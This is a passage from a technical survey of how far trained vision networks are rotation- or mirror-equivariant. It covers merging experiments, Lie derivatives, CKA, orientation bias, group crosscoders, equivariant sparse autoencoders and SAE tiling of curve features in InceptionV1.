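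Bökman and Kahl measured how far trained networks are from perfect mirror symmetry. They flipped a network's filters, matched each neuron in the flipped network to the original neuron with the most similar activations, and averaged the two sets of weights. They then rescaled the merged neurons to restore their usual range of activity. The share of accuracy lost in the merger is the measure of distance from symmetry. They trained up to 24 VGG11 networks of each type on CIFAR-10 and tested several versions of ResNet50 on ImageNet. In the table, "Penalty" means training also penalized differences between the outputs for an image and its mirror image. The output difference is given relative to the size of the outputs.

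| Network and training | Accuracy (%) | Output difference | Accuracy lost by merging (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11, no mirrored images | 87.9 | 0.41 | 5.0 |
| VGG11, mirrored images | 90.1 | 0.28 | 4.0 |
| VGG11, mirrored images and penalty | 89.2 | 0.06 | 0.2 |
| VGG11 with group convolution | 89.9 | almost 0 | 0.1 |
| ResNet50, older training recipe | 76.1 | 0.23 | 3.8 |
| ResNet50, newer training recipe | 80.3 | 0.28 | 5.5 |
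| ResNet50, older recipe and penalty | 75.4 | 0.07 | 0.5 |
| ResNet50, DINO (learned without labels) | 75.3 | 0.17 | 16.6 |

Networks trained with the penalty are almost perfectly mirror-symmetric internally, although the penalty applied only to their outputs. The evidence for ordinary training is mixed. Two unrelated VGG11 networks lose 5.1% of their accuracy when merged, so a VGG11 is only slightly closer to its own mirror image than to an unrelated VGG11. The difference is much larger for ResNet50. Merging a ResNet50 with its mirror image lowers accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points under the two standard recipes, while an earlier study found a loss of 20 points for unrelated ResNet50s.

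DINO doesn't fit the pattern. Its outputs are more symmetric than those of the two standard ResNet50s, but it loses far more accuracy when merged. Its layers may really be asymmetric, or the matching procedure may have paired the wrong neurons. Even on the group-convolutional networks, where Bökman and Kahl knew the correct pairs, the procedure made some mistakes, mainly because many filters were zero. They also looked only for plain swaps, not the rescaled swaps that ReLU would allow.

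Flipping all the filters in the older ResNet50 lowered its accuracy from 76.1% to 74.6%, because its layers move in steps of two across images with an even width. Flipping the filters had no effect on accuracy when the images were 225 pixels wide instead of 224. Using this width together with the penalty reduced the loss from merging to less than 0.01%.

All of these experiments concern horizontal flips. A perfect result would show that the network pairs left-bulging curves with right-bulging ones, but not whether either is a rotated copy of an upward-bulging curve.

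### Fitting a map to the activations

Researchers who measure rotation have used quite different methods. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a matrix $A_g$ and a vector $b_g$ that predict how a transformation $g$ changes the activations $\phi(x)$ of any image:

$$\phi(g\cdot x)\approx A_g\,\phi(x)+b_g.$$

Lenc and Vedaldi looked for a linear map, the same for every image, from a network's activations on an image to its activations on the rotated image. Finding a map without these restrictions would mean little, because if the activations preserve everything in the image, one could reconstruct the image, rotate it and compute the activations again. They also allowed only a few nonzero entries in each row of the map's matrix, which pushes the matrix towards a permutation.

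They first tried this on HOG, a hand-designed method that records the directions of edges in small cells of an image. Even for a patch of 5 by 5 cells, an unrestricted matrix had about a million entries, and it fitted 1,000 training photographs without generalizing to new ones. Matrices with few nonzero entries did much better. Most versions of HOG sort edges into nine orientations, so a quarter turn doesn't carry one orientation exactly onto another, a problem similar to that of the ten curve detectors.

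One study of convolutional networks inserted an extra layer that moves the activations to where they should be after the image is transformed, then mixes the neurons at nearby positions. This layer was trained so that the rest of the network would classify transformed photographs correctly. The study found that the activations in most layers change in a simple, linear way when a photograph is flipped or given a quarter turn.

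Like Erdogan and Lucic's fitted matrices, the extra layer can mix neurons, so this is weaker than finding rotated copies. The ReLU result doesn't rule out such mixtures, because it applies only to maps that work both before and after ReLU. Because the layer is trained on classification, it also needs to restore only what the classifier uses. *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks* (2023) adds that the method needs a separate optimization and gives results that are hard to interpret.

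### Matching neurons one at a time

To compute their score, described earlier, Bruintjes and colleagues pair each neuron with the one in its layer that best matches it after a rotation. They measure the match by correlation, which ignores a neuron's average activation and overall strength. Earlier studies often used cosine similarity, but in a test on a ResNet-44, scores based on it had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for the new scores.

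They applied the method to six ImageNet classifiers, using 2,000 photographs and rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees. Four were convolutional networks, including Inception-v3, a successor to InceptionV1. The other two, a vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, process images as patches. The early layers of all six scored higher on equivariance than on invariance, as in the small digit network described earlier. The convolutional networks scored higher than the other two before the final pooling step.

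Of the six networks compared, Inception-v3 and ResNeXt-101, both convolutional, had the most rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers but the least in their final ones. Rotation equivariance before the final pooling had little relation to accuracy, whereas shift equivariance in the early and middle layers was somewhat higher in the more accurate networks. Six networks are too few to draw firm conclusions from either comparison.

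To test whether the task causes a network to learn rotated copies of features, Bruintjes and colleagues trained a network on upright digits, on digits rotated by random quarter turns, and on rotated digits where each combination of digit and rotation was a separate category. Equivariance in the early and middle layers was about the same in all three cases. A network can therefore learn some rotated features even when its task doesn't involve rotation, which makes the rotated feature families in InceptionV1 less surprising.

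The method can't test angles such as 36 degrees, because it needs rotations that map the grid of activations onto itself. It also takes the best match from the whole layer, so some agreement will arise by chance, particularly in layers with many neurons.

### Very small rotations

Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, went to the opposite extreme and measured the effect of an infinitesimal rotation. If $R_t$ turns an image by angle $t$, their measure is

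$$\mathcal{L}f(x)=\frac{d}{dt}\Big|_{t=0}R_{-t}\,f(R_t\,x).$$

The formula measures how fast a network's output, once rotated back, changes as the input is rotated slightly. An output that is a list of category scores doesn't need rotating back. The rate of change, or derivative, is zero for an equivariant network. The error score is the squared size of this derivative, averaged over outputs and images.

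Gruver and colleagues tested 410 classifiers and found that more accurate networks generally had less equivariance error under shifts, rotations and shears. Among networks of similar accuracy, convolutional ones were no more equivariant than transformers, even though convolution has shift symmetry built in. Larger models, more data and better training recipes often reduced the error more than architectural changes designed to reduce it.

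The derivative also obeys the chain rule, so it can be used to calculate how much each layer contributes to the error. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from nonlinear steps such as ReLU. ReLU cuts off the negative half of a smooth wave, which creates sharp bends that contain higher spatial frequencies. If these frequencies are too high for the grid, they appear as false coarse patterns, an effect called aliasing. The false patterns move by the wrong amount when the image moves. In a ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation as for shifts, which suggests that aliasing is a major cause of both.

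Trained networks followed rotation symmetry well on their training photographs, less well on test photographs, and least well on medical images. But a transformer fine-tuned on digits at every angle misclassified only 1.14% of new examples, compared with 2.28% for Cohen and Welling's original group-convolutional network and 0.68% for Weiler and Cesa's.

The measure uses infinitesimal rotations, so it gives no direct information about quarter turns. It also misses symmetry in feature families, because it assumes that each neuron's activation map may rotate but must stay with the same neuron. When a curve rotates slightly, one curve detector's response falls and a neighbouring detector's rises, and the measure counts this as an error. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) confirmed the problem with networks designed to be exactly equivariant. Under the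 same assumption about the outputs, the error measure failed to detect the symmetry in any of them.

Bruintjes and colleagues found an advantage for convolutional networks, but Gruver and colleagues did not. The results probably differ because Gruver's group compared final outputs after tiny transformations, while Bruintjes's group compared intermediate layers after large rotations and allowed neurons to swap.

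### Comparing similarities between images

Schlesinger and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no assumption about which neuron replaces which. It takes a set of images and records how similar the activations are for every pair, in a table $K$. It then rotates all the images and makes a second table, $K'$. After centring both tables, it calculates

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}'^2}}.$$

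Reordering the neurons doesn't affect how similar the activations for two images are, so a complete family of rotated copies gives a score of exactly 1. Any rotation or reflection of the activation space also gives a score of 1, even if it mixes neurons, so a score of 1 doesn't prove that there is a complete family.

They checked the idea on all 65,536 possible images of 4 by 4 black and white pixels, where they could calculate exactly how much information the outputs before and after a rotation share. On a scale from 0 to 1, a Sobel edge filter scored 1.0 after a half turn and 0.195 after a quarter turn. A half turn only reverses the sign of the filter's output, but a measure that requires the output to stay the same would count this as a large error. CKA is a practical substitute for the exact calculation in real networks, but it can score too low. Squaring some of the outputs of an exactly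 equivariant filter, in a way that lost no information, lowered the score from 1 to 0.74, compared with 0.007 for a filter without the symmetry.

In tests on image recognition, image-to-image tasks and three-dimensional point clouds, training on transformed inputs usually raised the symmetry score. This supports the view that networks learn symmetry from data, but it doesn't show whether their neurons form families.

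| Measure | Rotations | Does it allow neurons to swap? | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenc and Vedaldi: fitted map | quarter turns, in networks | yes, and to mix | whether single neurons are copies |
| Bruintjes and colleagues: best match | multiples of 90° | yes | symmetry at other angles, or a consistent set of swaps |
| Gruver and colleagues: Lie derivative | infinitesimal | no | whether a layer contains rotated families |
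| Schlesinger and colleagues: CKA | quarter turns, or 16 sampled angles | yes, and to mix | how the activations change |

### Upright photographs

Convolution gives a network approximate shift symmetry before training begins, and photographs reinforce it because objects can appear almost anywhere in the frame. Neither reason applies to rotation, and the argument for mirror symmetry does not extend to rotation either. A copy of the network with rotated filters would have to be trained on rotated photographs, and sideways dogs and upside-down houses are much rarer than upright ones.

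*Emergence of brain-like mirror-symmetric viewpoint tuning in convolutional neural networks* (Farzmahdi, Zarco and colleagues, 2024) found that equivariance in trained AlexNet was highest for left-right flips, lower for upside-down flips and lowest for quarter turns. The measure doesn't account for cases where a transformation swaps the responses of different neurons, so it mostly reflects neurons that are symmetric themselves.

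An untrained AlexNet had a smaller gap between left-right and upside-down flips than a trained one, so training contributes to the special status of left-right flips. The gap between upside-down flips and quarter turns remained, so it comes largely from the test images. Farzmahdi and colleagues suggest that this is because a quarter turn exchanges vertical and horizontal edges, which may not be equally common, while a flip leaves their proportions unchanged. With random noise as input, the untrained network showed no equivariance to any of the three transformations.

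Training photographs also affect how a network represents individual orientations. Vertical and horizontal edges are more common than diagonal ones, and people and many animals see small differences in orientation best near the vertical and horizontal. In *Biased orientation representations can be explained by experience with nonuniform training set statistics*, Henderson and Serences (2021) tested whether the images alone can produce this bias. They trained 12 copies of the network VGG-16 on ImageNet, four with upright photographs, four with photographs rotated by 22.5 degrees and four with photographs rotated by 45 degrees. A circular mask hid the photographs' straight borders, which would otherwise have added extra edges.

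They then showed the networks images filtered to contain a single orientation, in steps of one degree, and estimated how well each layer could distinguish neighbouring orientations. For one unit (a neuron at one position) with tuning curve $f(\theta)$ and response variance $v(\theta)$, the estimate is

$$\mathrm{FI}(\theta)=\frac{f'(\theta)^2}{v(\theta)},$$

known as the Fisher information. It is high where the response changes steeply with orientation and varies little between images of the same orientation. Adding it up over all units gives the value for the layer.

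In the networks trained on upright photographs, discrimination was best a few degrees on either side of vertical and horizontal. More units preferred vertical and horizontal than other orientations, and those units had narrower tuning curves. Discrimination was best slightly to the side because a tuning curve is flat at its peak, so a unit's response barely changes there. In the networks trained on rotated photographs, the whole pattern rotated by the same angle as the photographs. The square pixel grid was the same for all the networks, so it can't be the main cause of the bias. An untrained network had only a weak bias, which in the deepest layer was less than a fifth as strong as in the trained networks.

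In VGG-16, the bias toward vertical and horizontal orientations was small or absent in the first four to six layers and grew with depth. This pattern may depend on the test images, since many first-layer units also preferred vertical or horizontal when tested with fine gratings. The researchers excluded the roughly 30% of units whose tuning curves didn't fit a simple bell shape. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* reports a similar, human-like pattern of sensitivity in three other networks trained on ImageNet, so the bias isn't limited to VGG-16.

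These results conflict with the idea of an exact rotation family, in which every member has the same tuning curve and differs only in its preferred angle. In VGG-16, tuning width depends on the angle, and some angles have more units than others. An uneven mix of angles in the training images might likewise contribute to the gaps between InceptionV1's curve neurons, though Henderson and Serences tested straight orientations, not curves.

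Quarter turns are a weak test for this kind of asymmetry because they turn vertical edges into horizontal ones, both of which are common, and one diagonal into the other. A network could treat the two directions in each pair alike and still represent vertical edges much better than diagonal ones. Only a test at angles such as 45 degrees would reveal the difference, and the pixel grid makes measurement hardest at those angles.

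### Symmetric averages of asymmetric networks

Showing a network every rotation of each training image removes the upright bias from the data. Gerken and Kessel proved in 2024 that the average output of many infinitely wide networks trained this way is equivariant to rotation, and *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of ordinary size.

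The proof uses rotated copies of whole networks, much like the mirrored copy in Bökman and Kahl's argument. Let $\Phi_A(x)$ be the output of a classifier with weights $A$. Rotating the image has the same effect as rotating all the filters the other way, so $\Phi_A(g\cdot x)=\Phi_{g^{-1}A}(x)$. If the initial weights are random numbers from a bell curve, a filter and its rotated copy are equally likely. Training on all rotations equally treats the two alike, so they remain equally likely at every step. Averaging over all possible networks then gives

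$$\mathbb{E}_A[\Phi_A(g\cdot x)]=\mathbb{E}_A[\Phi_{g^{-1}A}(x)]=\mathbb{E}_A[\Phi_A(x)].$$

The average is the same for the rotated image as for the original, even if the image is unlike anything in the training data. The filters must have a shape that permits rotation. For example, a square filter works for quarter turns, but one with a missing corner does not.

In an experiment with 1,000 small networks trained on randomly rotated digits, the networks' averaged prediction was the same for, on average, 3.97 of an image's four rotations. For greyscale photographs from CIFAR-10, which were not in the training data, the figure was 3.89. Perfect symmetry would give 4, but the theorem guarantees this only for an infinite collection of networks. Using filters with missing corners lowered the two figures to 3.91 and 3.66.

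None of this requires any single network to be symmetric. Suppose one network assigns "pear" a 90% probability when a picture of a pear is upright and 50% when it is upside down. Its rotated copy gives 50% and 90%. Their average is 70% in both orientations, although each network depends heavily on orientation and neither needs to contain a pair of rotated neurons. The theorem also covers only outputs and assumes training images at every rotation. InceptionV1 was trained on mostly upright photographs, and the question is about its neurons. To draw conclusions about the inside of a single network, Bökman and Kahl had to add the conjecture that separately trained networks are nearly identical once their neurons are reordered.

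## Methods that find feature families automatically

Researchers found the feature families described in 2020 by inspecting neurons one at a time. Olah's group estimated that it understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Closer study took even longer, and the hand-sorted photographs in *Curve Detectors* covered only one neuron. Researchers also had to judge by eye which neurons belonged to the same family.

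A sparse autoencoder replaces neurons with cleaner features but doesn't sort them into families. It has a separate dictionary entry for a curve at each orientation, and nothing in the dictionary connects these entries. In 2024 Gorton proposed the group crosscoder, which learns the connections along with the features.

### Group crosscoders

The method adapts the crosscoder, which Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced for language models in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder reconstructs several layers at once from one list of feature strengths, so each feature has a single strength but a separate direction in every layer. Lindsey and colleagues expect that training an SAE on each layer and matching up the features afterwards would be difficult in practice, partly because SAE training involves randomness.

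Gorton replaced the layers with copies of one image, transformed by the group of 16 rotations and 16 reflections described earlier. To prepare the data and train the crosscoder:

1. Make all 32 versions of an ImageNet photograph and run each one through InceptionV1 as far as 3b.
2. Undo the transformation on each grid of activations, so that the same part of the photograph is in the same place on all 32 grids.
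3. Pick ten positions, favouring those where the original photograph produces strong activations. Stay inside a circle, because rotation pushes the corners out of the frame.
4. At each position, join the 32 activation vectors into one. Each has 480 numbers, so the joined vector $x$ has 15,360.
5. Train the crosscoder to predict all of $x$ from $x_0$, the 480 numbers that belong to the original photograph.

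The crosscoder computes the feature strengths $f$ and the prediction $\hat x$ as

$$f(x_0)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d f(x_0)+b_d,$$

and training minimizes the average over all positions of

$$\|x-\hat x\|^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i(x_0)\,\|W_{d,i}\|.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty that keeps the number of active features small, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. $W_{d,i}$ is the dictionary vector of feature $i$. The penalty includes its length because training could otherwise reduce this term by making every strength tiny and every dictionary vector long.

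Lindsey and colleagues used a slightly different penalty in their experiments, the sum of the lengths of a feature's separate blocks. For 32 blocks of length 1, the sum is 32, whereas the length of the joined vector is only $\sqrt{32}\approx5.7$. Using the sum discourages a feature from spreading over many blocks. Gorton's choice seems reasonable here, since a photograph of a curve still contains a curve after any rotation, so the feature should have something to predict in every block.

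Reading only the original photograph also lets feature visualization work as it does for an ordinary SAE, without optimizing 32 versions of an image at once.

### Comparing features under rotation

Each dictionary vector has 32 blocks, one for each transformation. For a curve feature, the first block is the pattern of activity the curve produces in 3b, the second is the pattern it produces when rotated by 22.5 degrees, and so on for every orientation in the group.

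A smaller example with only the four quarter turns shows how this connects the members of a family. Let R, U, L and D be the activity patterns for arcs that bulge right, up, left and down, and suppose they are equally strong and at right angles to one another. The feature for right-bulging arcs has the blocks (R, U, L, D), because each anticlockwise turn moves the bulge by 90 degrees. The feature for upward arcs has the blocks (U, L, D, R). No block in one vector matches the block in the same position in the other, so their cosine similarity is 0. If the last block of the second vector moves to the front, the vectors are identical and the similarity is 1.

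Gorton scores every pair of features by the best match that any transformation $g$ in the group can produce:

$$S_{ij}=\max_{g}\,\cos\big(W_{d,i},\;g\cdot W_{d,j}\big).$$

Here $g$ rearranges the blocks without changing the numbers inside them. A rotation shifts the blocks around the circle. A reflection swaps the rotated and mirrored halves of the vector and reverses the order of the blocks within each half, because a clockwise turn looks anticlockwise in a mirror. Taking the largest of 32 similarities also raises the scores of unrelated features, so high scores need to be compared with those expected by chance.

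Comparing the blocks within one vector shows the feature's own symmetry, or stabilizer. In the small example, a horizontal line has the blocks (H, V, H, V), so its first and third blocks match. With 16 rotations, the matching blocks are eight steps, or 180 degrees, apart. Gorton used this comparison to measure the symmetries of the curve and line features described earlier, and the same calculation would work for every feature in the dictionary.

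### The map of 3b

Gorton used UMAP, a program that places similar items near one another on a low-dimensional map, to see whether the scores sort features into families. UMAP arranged the features by their best-match scores, first in four dimensions and then in two. Most of the distinct clusters on the map correspond to families that Olah's group had proposed by hand. One cluster contains divots and corners, arranged roughly from rounded to angular.

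An ordinary SAE trained on the same layer gave a less orderly map. Some families, such as the curves, had internal structure, but there was no obvious division between families.

The group crosscoder's advantage in that comparison may have little to do with the features it learned. Its map used the best match over 32 transformations, while the SAE's map used plain cosine similarity, which misses the relation between curves at different orientations. A fairer test would also account for the transformations when comparing the SAE's features. Gorton had worked on such a method earlier. It records how strongly an SAE feature responds to every transformed version of many images, then rearranges those responses instead of the blocks. The paper describes the procedure but leaves out its results, and notes that the lists of responses become too long to analyse easily. Without those results, we can't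 tell how much of the improvement comes from the crosscoder and how much from the scoring.

The evidence is also largely visual. UMAP can exaggerate gaps between groups, and the distance between two clusters on its maps has little meaning. Gorton doesn't report how many features were grouped with the right family, and all the results come from one layer of one network. People already knew the families in that layer, so the map is better evidence that the method can recover known families than that it can find new ones.

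*fmxcoders* reports that in crosscoders for language models, only one or two layers on average drive each feature's activation. The dictionary vectors misleadingly suggest that the whole network shares each feature, because they spread evenly across layers. A group crosscoder can't fail in quite the same way, because only the original photograph drives its features. But its dictionary vectors could still mislead, because each block records what tends to happen when a photograph is rotated. A direct check would be to rotate new photographs and see whether the feature predicted by the best match takes over, as the curve neurons did in 2020.

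### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Erdogan and Lucic, whose paper dates from 2025 and has since had a 2026 revision, take a different approach. If an ordinary SAE needs a separate entry for each object in each orientation, then a symmetric dataset multiplies the number of entries. They assume instead that rotating the image leaves the feature strengths unchanged and rotates the directions:

$$\psi(g\cdot x)\approx\sum_i z_i(x)\,\rho(g)\,D_i,$$

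where $\psi(x)$ is the layer's activation vector for image $x$, $z_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, $D_i$ is its direction and $\rho(g)$ is a matrix that depends on the transformation but not on the image.

The equivariant SAE has two parts, which train separately. One is an SAE that should produce the same features whichever way up the image is. In the simplest of three versions, it receives the activations for a transformed image and has to reconstruct those for the image in a chosen standard position, with the error

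$$\|\psi(x)-D(E(\psi(g\cdot x)))\|^2,$$

where $E$ is the encoder and $D$ the decoder. The other two versions reconstruct only the standard image and add a penalty when transforming it changes the features or the output.

The second part is a matrix $M$ that applies the basic rotation to the activations. Training starts with the identity matrix and adjusts it so that $M^p\psi(x)$ is close to the activations for the image rotated $p$ times. Groups that include flips need a second matrix. A family then consists of a direction $D_i$, $MD_i$, $M^2D_i$ and so on. This is close to the description of a family by a template and a group.

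### How much the matrix explains

Earlier results showed that $M$ explains more than 97% of the variation in three networks. That figure needs a baseline, because some networks barely respond to rotation, and for those, predicting no change also works well. Erdogan and Lucic compute this baseline by replacing $M$ with the identity. The last column below, calculated from their figures for quarter turns, gives the share of the baseline's error that the learned matrix removes.

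| Network and images | Variance explained by $M$ | Variance explained by "no change" | Error removed by $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, shapes | 99.3% | 17.6% | 99% |
| Fully connected network, shapes | 99.8% | 66.8% | 99% |
| Vision transformer, shapes | 98.1% | 95.0% | 62% |
| Convolutional network, galaxies | 94.2% | 90.8% | 37% |
| Vision transformer, blood cells | 88.3% | 77.7% | 48% |

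The results for the two small networks, which were trained only on the shapes, strongly support the linear assumption. For the three large networks, most of the high score comes from activations that hardly change, and for galaxies the matrix accounts for just over a third of the change that does occur. It is unclear whether the rest is noise or a transformation that no single matrix can express.

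### Features that reconstruct worse but work better

Erdogan and Lucic first tested the method on artificial data with known features. Each input was a vector of 16 numbers built from 8, 16, 18 or 32 true features, and a known matrix stood in for the rotation. With more features than dimensions, the equivariant SAEs found directions closer to the true ones than ordinary SAEs did, and their features were better at indicating when a true feature was present. But the equivariant SAEs reconstructed the inputs less accurately. Erdogan and Lucic suggest that this is because an ordinary SAE can reduce its error with directions that match no true feature but help reconstruct many unrelated inputs.

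This test suits the equivariant SAE because the data obey exactly the rule it assumes, but crowding still worsens its performance. In a version with 32 features and randomly chosen standard positions, the best learned feature for detecting a true one had an F1 score of only 0.29 to 0.45, on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalizes both misses and false alarms.

In the next test, each picture contained four shapes, one in each quarter of the image. A classifier used the SAEs' reconstructions to answer 180 yes-or-no questions about the pictures. The scores below are F1 scores averaged over the three networks. They are for SAEs with eight active features, a group that includes flips as well as quarter turns, and reconstructions that each use the 16 most relevant features.

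| Question | Ordinary SAE | Ordinary SAE, four times as many features | Equivariant SAEs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this shape present? | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| Is it present in this position? | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.58–0.60 |
| Is it present in this orientation? | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.82–0.84 |
| Is it present in this position and orientation? | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.60–0.62 |

The equivariant SAEs have a large advantage only on questions about orientation, and the larger ordinary SAE beats them on position. This advantage may come from how the reconstruction is made rather than from better features. The invariant part of an equivariant SAE discards the rotation, so restoring it requires the right power of $M$, and the method as described takes that power from the known rotation of the image. The reconstruction would then contain part of the answer to any question about orientation.

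The galaxy and blood-cell tests avoid this problem because the classifiers used only feature strengths and the categories didn't depend on orientation. One dataset has 10,000 galaxies in four categories, and the other has 41,906 single blood cells of 18 types. Equivariant SAEs gave the most accurate classifiers on both. On galaxies, they matched a classifier that used the network's own activations. Erdogan and Lucic acknowledge that using those activations directly often works better than using any SAE.

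Ordinary SAEs again had the lowest reconstruction error on both datasets. Among the three equivariant versions, the one that reconstructed galaxies best was the worst at classifying them, so a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee useful features. But for the two small networks in the shapes test, the equivariant SAEs tended to have both lower reconstruction error and more useful features.

Part of the reconstruction error may be unavoidable. A galaxy has no right way up, so the encoder can't distinguish a galaxy in its standard position from a rotated picture of another one. The two cases require different outputs, and an invariant SAE can at best compromise between them.

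The same difficulty would arise for the curves in InceptionV1, which Erdogan and Lucic did not examine. An upright photograph contains arcs at every orientation, so an upward arc could be in its original position or could be a right-bulging arc from a photograph rotated by 90 degrees. The activations in 3b would be much the same in either case. An SAE that treated all orientations as equivalent might learn a single "curve" feature, but its output would no longer show which way the curve bulges.

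### What each method needs

The group crosscoder is thus the more natural tool for listing the members of a family, while the equivariant SAE is better suited to tasks where orientation doesn't matter. They also differ in size. For a dictionary of 1,000 features in 3b, they would have the following numbers of weights, excluding the encoder.

| | Group crosscoder | Equivariant SAE |
|---|---|---|
| With 32 transformations | 15.4 million | 0.94 million |
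| With 64 transformations | 30.7 million | 0.94 million |
| What the researcher supplies | every transformation | one or two basic transformations and a standard position for each image |
| What each feature has | one block per transformation | one direction, with the matrices shared by all features |

A crosscoder needs 480 numbers per feature for every transformation, while the equivariant SAE needs only 480 per feature plus two shared 480-by-480 matrices. The equivariant SAE's size doesn't depend on the number of rotations, but its matrices grow with the square of the number of neurons.

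Gorton suggests adding changes of hue or scale to the group. Combining eight hue shifts with 16 rotations, as in the colour-contrast family, would require 128 blocks and 61,440 numbers per feature. Scale is harder to add because repeatedly enlarging an image never returns it to its original size.

Both methods require the researcher to choose a group of transformations beforehand. They can show that a feature is invariant to some transformations in the group, but not that the group is missing one. For example, a group crosscoder given only rotations and reflections cannot match a red-and-cyan contrast detector with a yellow-and-blue one, so the researcher must first suspect that hue matters to find this relationship.

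### Learning the group itself

Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2022), in *LieGG*, look for the symmetries of a trained network without naming them first. They describe a continuous family of transformations by its generator, a matrix $\mathfrak h$ that specifies the first tiny step. For rotations of the plane, the generator is

$$\mathfrak h=\begin{pmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},$$

which moves each point at right angles to the line joining it to the centre. If a tiny step doesn't change the network's output $F$ for an image $I$, then

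$$\sum_p \frac{\partial F}{\partial I(p)}\;\nabla I(p)\cdot(\mathfrak h\,p)=0,$$

where $p$ runs over the pixel positions and $\nabla I(p)$ is the direction and rate at which brightness changes there. Every training image gives one such equation, and the four entries of $\mathfrak h$ are the only unknowns. A standard matrix calculation then finds the generators that come closest to satisfying all the equations.

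The method recovered rotation from fully connected networks that had learned to read rotated digits. In a two-layer network, the symmetry was imprecise and mixed with some stretching and shearing. It was cleaner in a six-layer network with four times as many weights.

Moskalev and colleagues limit their search to transformations that a 2 by 2 matrix can perform on the plane, because there are too many ways to mix pixels to search them all. This excludes changes of hue and plain shifts. The method also looks for transformations that leave the output unchanged, whereas rotating a photograph changes which curve detector responds. Another objection to examining trained networks this way, raised in *LieAugmenter* (2025), is that a network may do well on its task without learning the symmetry in the data.

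*Bispectral Neural Networks* (Sanborn, Shewmake and colleagues, 2022) describes a network that instead learns a group of transformations from examples. The training data must show which inputs are transformed versions of one another, but not what the transformation is. The network has to give the same output for all versions of an input, while its first layer keeps enough information to rebuild that input. When the network was trained on 100 small patches of natural photographs and their shifted copies, its first-layer weights became waves. Training on rotated copies produced the circular equivalent.

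The group's structure can then be read from the weights. For example, on a row of eight pixels that wraps around, multiplying a two-cycle wave by a three-cycle wave, pixel by pixel, gives a five-cycle wave. A table listing the product of each pair of waves is the group's multiplication table. Sanborn and colleagues recovered this table exactly for all three eight-element groups in which the order of the transformations doesn't matter.

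That restriction excludes the group in Gorton's study, because flipping an image and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first. Marchetti and colleagues later extended the theory to such groups. But in both their study and the one it extends, the researchers trained special networks on orbits they had generated from a known group. They did not extract a group from an existing classifier such as InceptionV1.

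Other methods also need some restriction. *A Unified Framework for Discovering Discrete Symmetries* (2023) searches for an unknown group only among groups that reorder the inputs. *Spectral Discovery of Continuous Symmetries via Generalized Fourier Transforms* (2026) finds a continuous group while training a new model to make predictions, so it also isn't designed for an existing network.

*Latent Space Symmetry Discovery* (2023) presents perhaps the most flexible of these methods. The method learns a nonlinear mapping from the data to a simpler space, and a group that acts on that space by matrices. In principle, this could describe changes that no simple rule produces in pixels, such as lengthening a dog's snout. Its theoretical guarantee covers only compact groups, which include rotations but not unlimited enlargement, though experiments suggest that it can learn some others. Erdogan and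 Lucic chose not to use it because the symmetry it finds acts on the new space rather than directly on the network's activations. They add that methods that learn matrices for the group elements would need vastly more parameters for layers with around a thousand neurons.

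## Many curve detectors or one continuous curve feature

Olah and colleagues counted ten curve detectors in layer 3b. Gorton used a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to find others at orientations in between, and a newer tool represents every curve orientation with a single feature. All three results are from the same layer of the same network, so at least part of the difference must come from the tools.

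### Curve features in the gaps

Gorton trained the SAE on the branch of 3b that contains most of the curve neurons. The branch has 96 neurons, and the dictionary had 768 entries, eight times as many. Gorton then tested the features with the kind of drawn curves that the Circuits team had used on neurons in 2020. Some features closely matched the known curve neurons. Others, each a combination of neurons, peaked at orientations where no single neuron did, filling several of the gaps.

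Gorton also examined 3b:359, a double curve detector. The SAE split it mainly into a feature for left curves, a feature for right curves and a feature that still detected double curves. Gorton suspected that the double-curve feature was a failure of the SAE, and trained two more SAEs with higher sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation fell for the double-curve feature and rose for the two single-curve features.

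The penalty explains why the double-curve feature should shrink. Suppose a left curve produces the activation vector $v$. One dictionary direction along $v$ can describe it with a penalty of $\|v\|$. Two directions that only add up to $v$ incur a larger penalty unless they are parallel. A heavier penalty therefore favours the single-curve feature over a mixture of single and double. This supports the idea that 3b:359 is in superposition, with two curve features sharing one neuron. The number of features also depends on the penalty the researcher chooses, since the same neuron corresponds to three features at one penalty and closer to two at a higher one.

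Gorton called the study a very early report and offered examples rather than a systematic survey. Restricting the SAE to one branch was another limitation. When Gorton later trained SAEs on all of 3b, many features were spread across branches, and even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its positive weight in the branch studied first. Curve features were among the most concentrated, so the restriction probably matters less for them than for other features.

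### Why an SAE covers a circle with many directions

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on one of the simplest continuous features, points on a circle. Two numbers are enough to locate any point, but SAEs with more directions achieved a slightly lower loss. With 24 directions, each one fired only on a short arc. Covering a continuous feature with many local directions is called tiling.

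Tiling lowers the loss because of the sparsity penalty. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so it needs at least four directions to reach the whole circle conveniently: right, up, left and down. A point at 45 degrees then takes a strength of 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upward. The penalty applies to their sum, 1.41, although the point is only 1 unit from the centre. A fifth direction at 45 degrees would describe the same point with a strength of 1. With $n$ evenly spaced directions and the best possible strengths for each point, the average sum is

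$$\frac{\tan(\pi/n)}{\pi/n},$$

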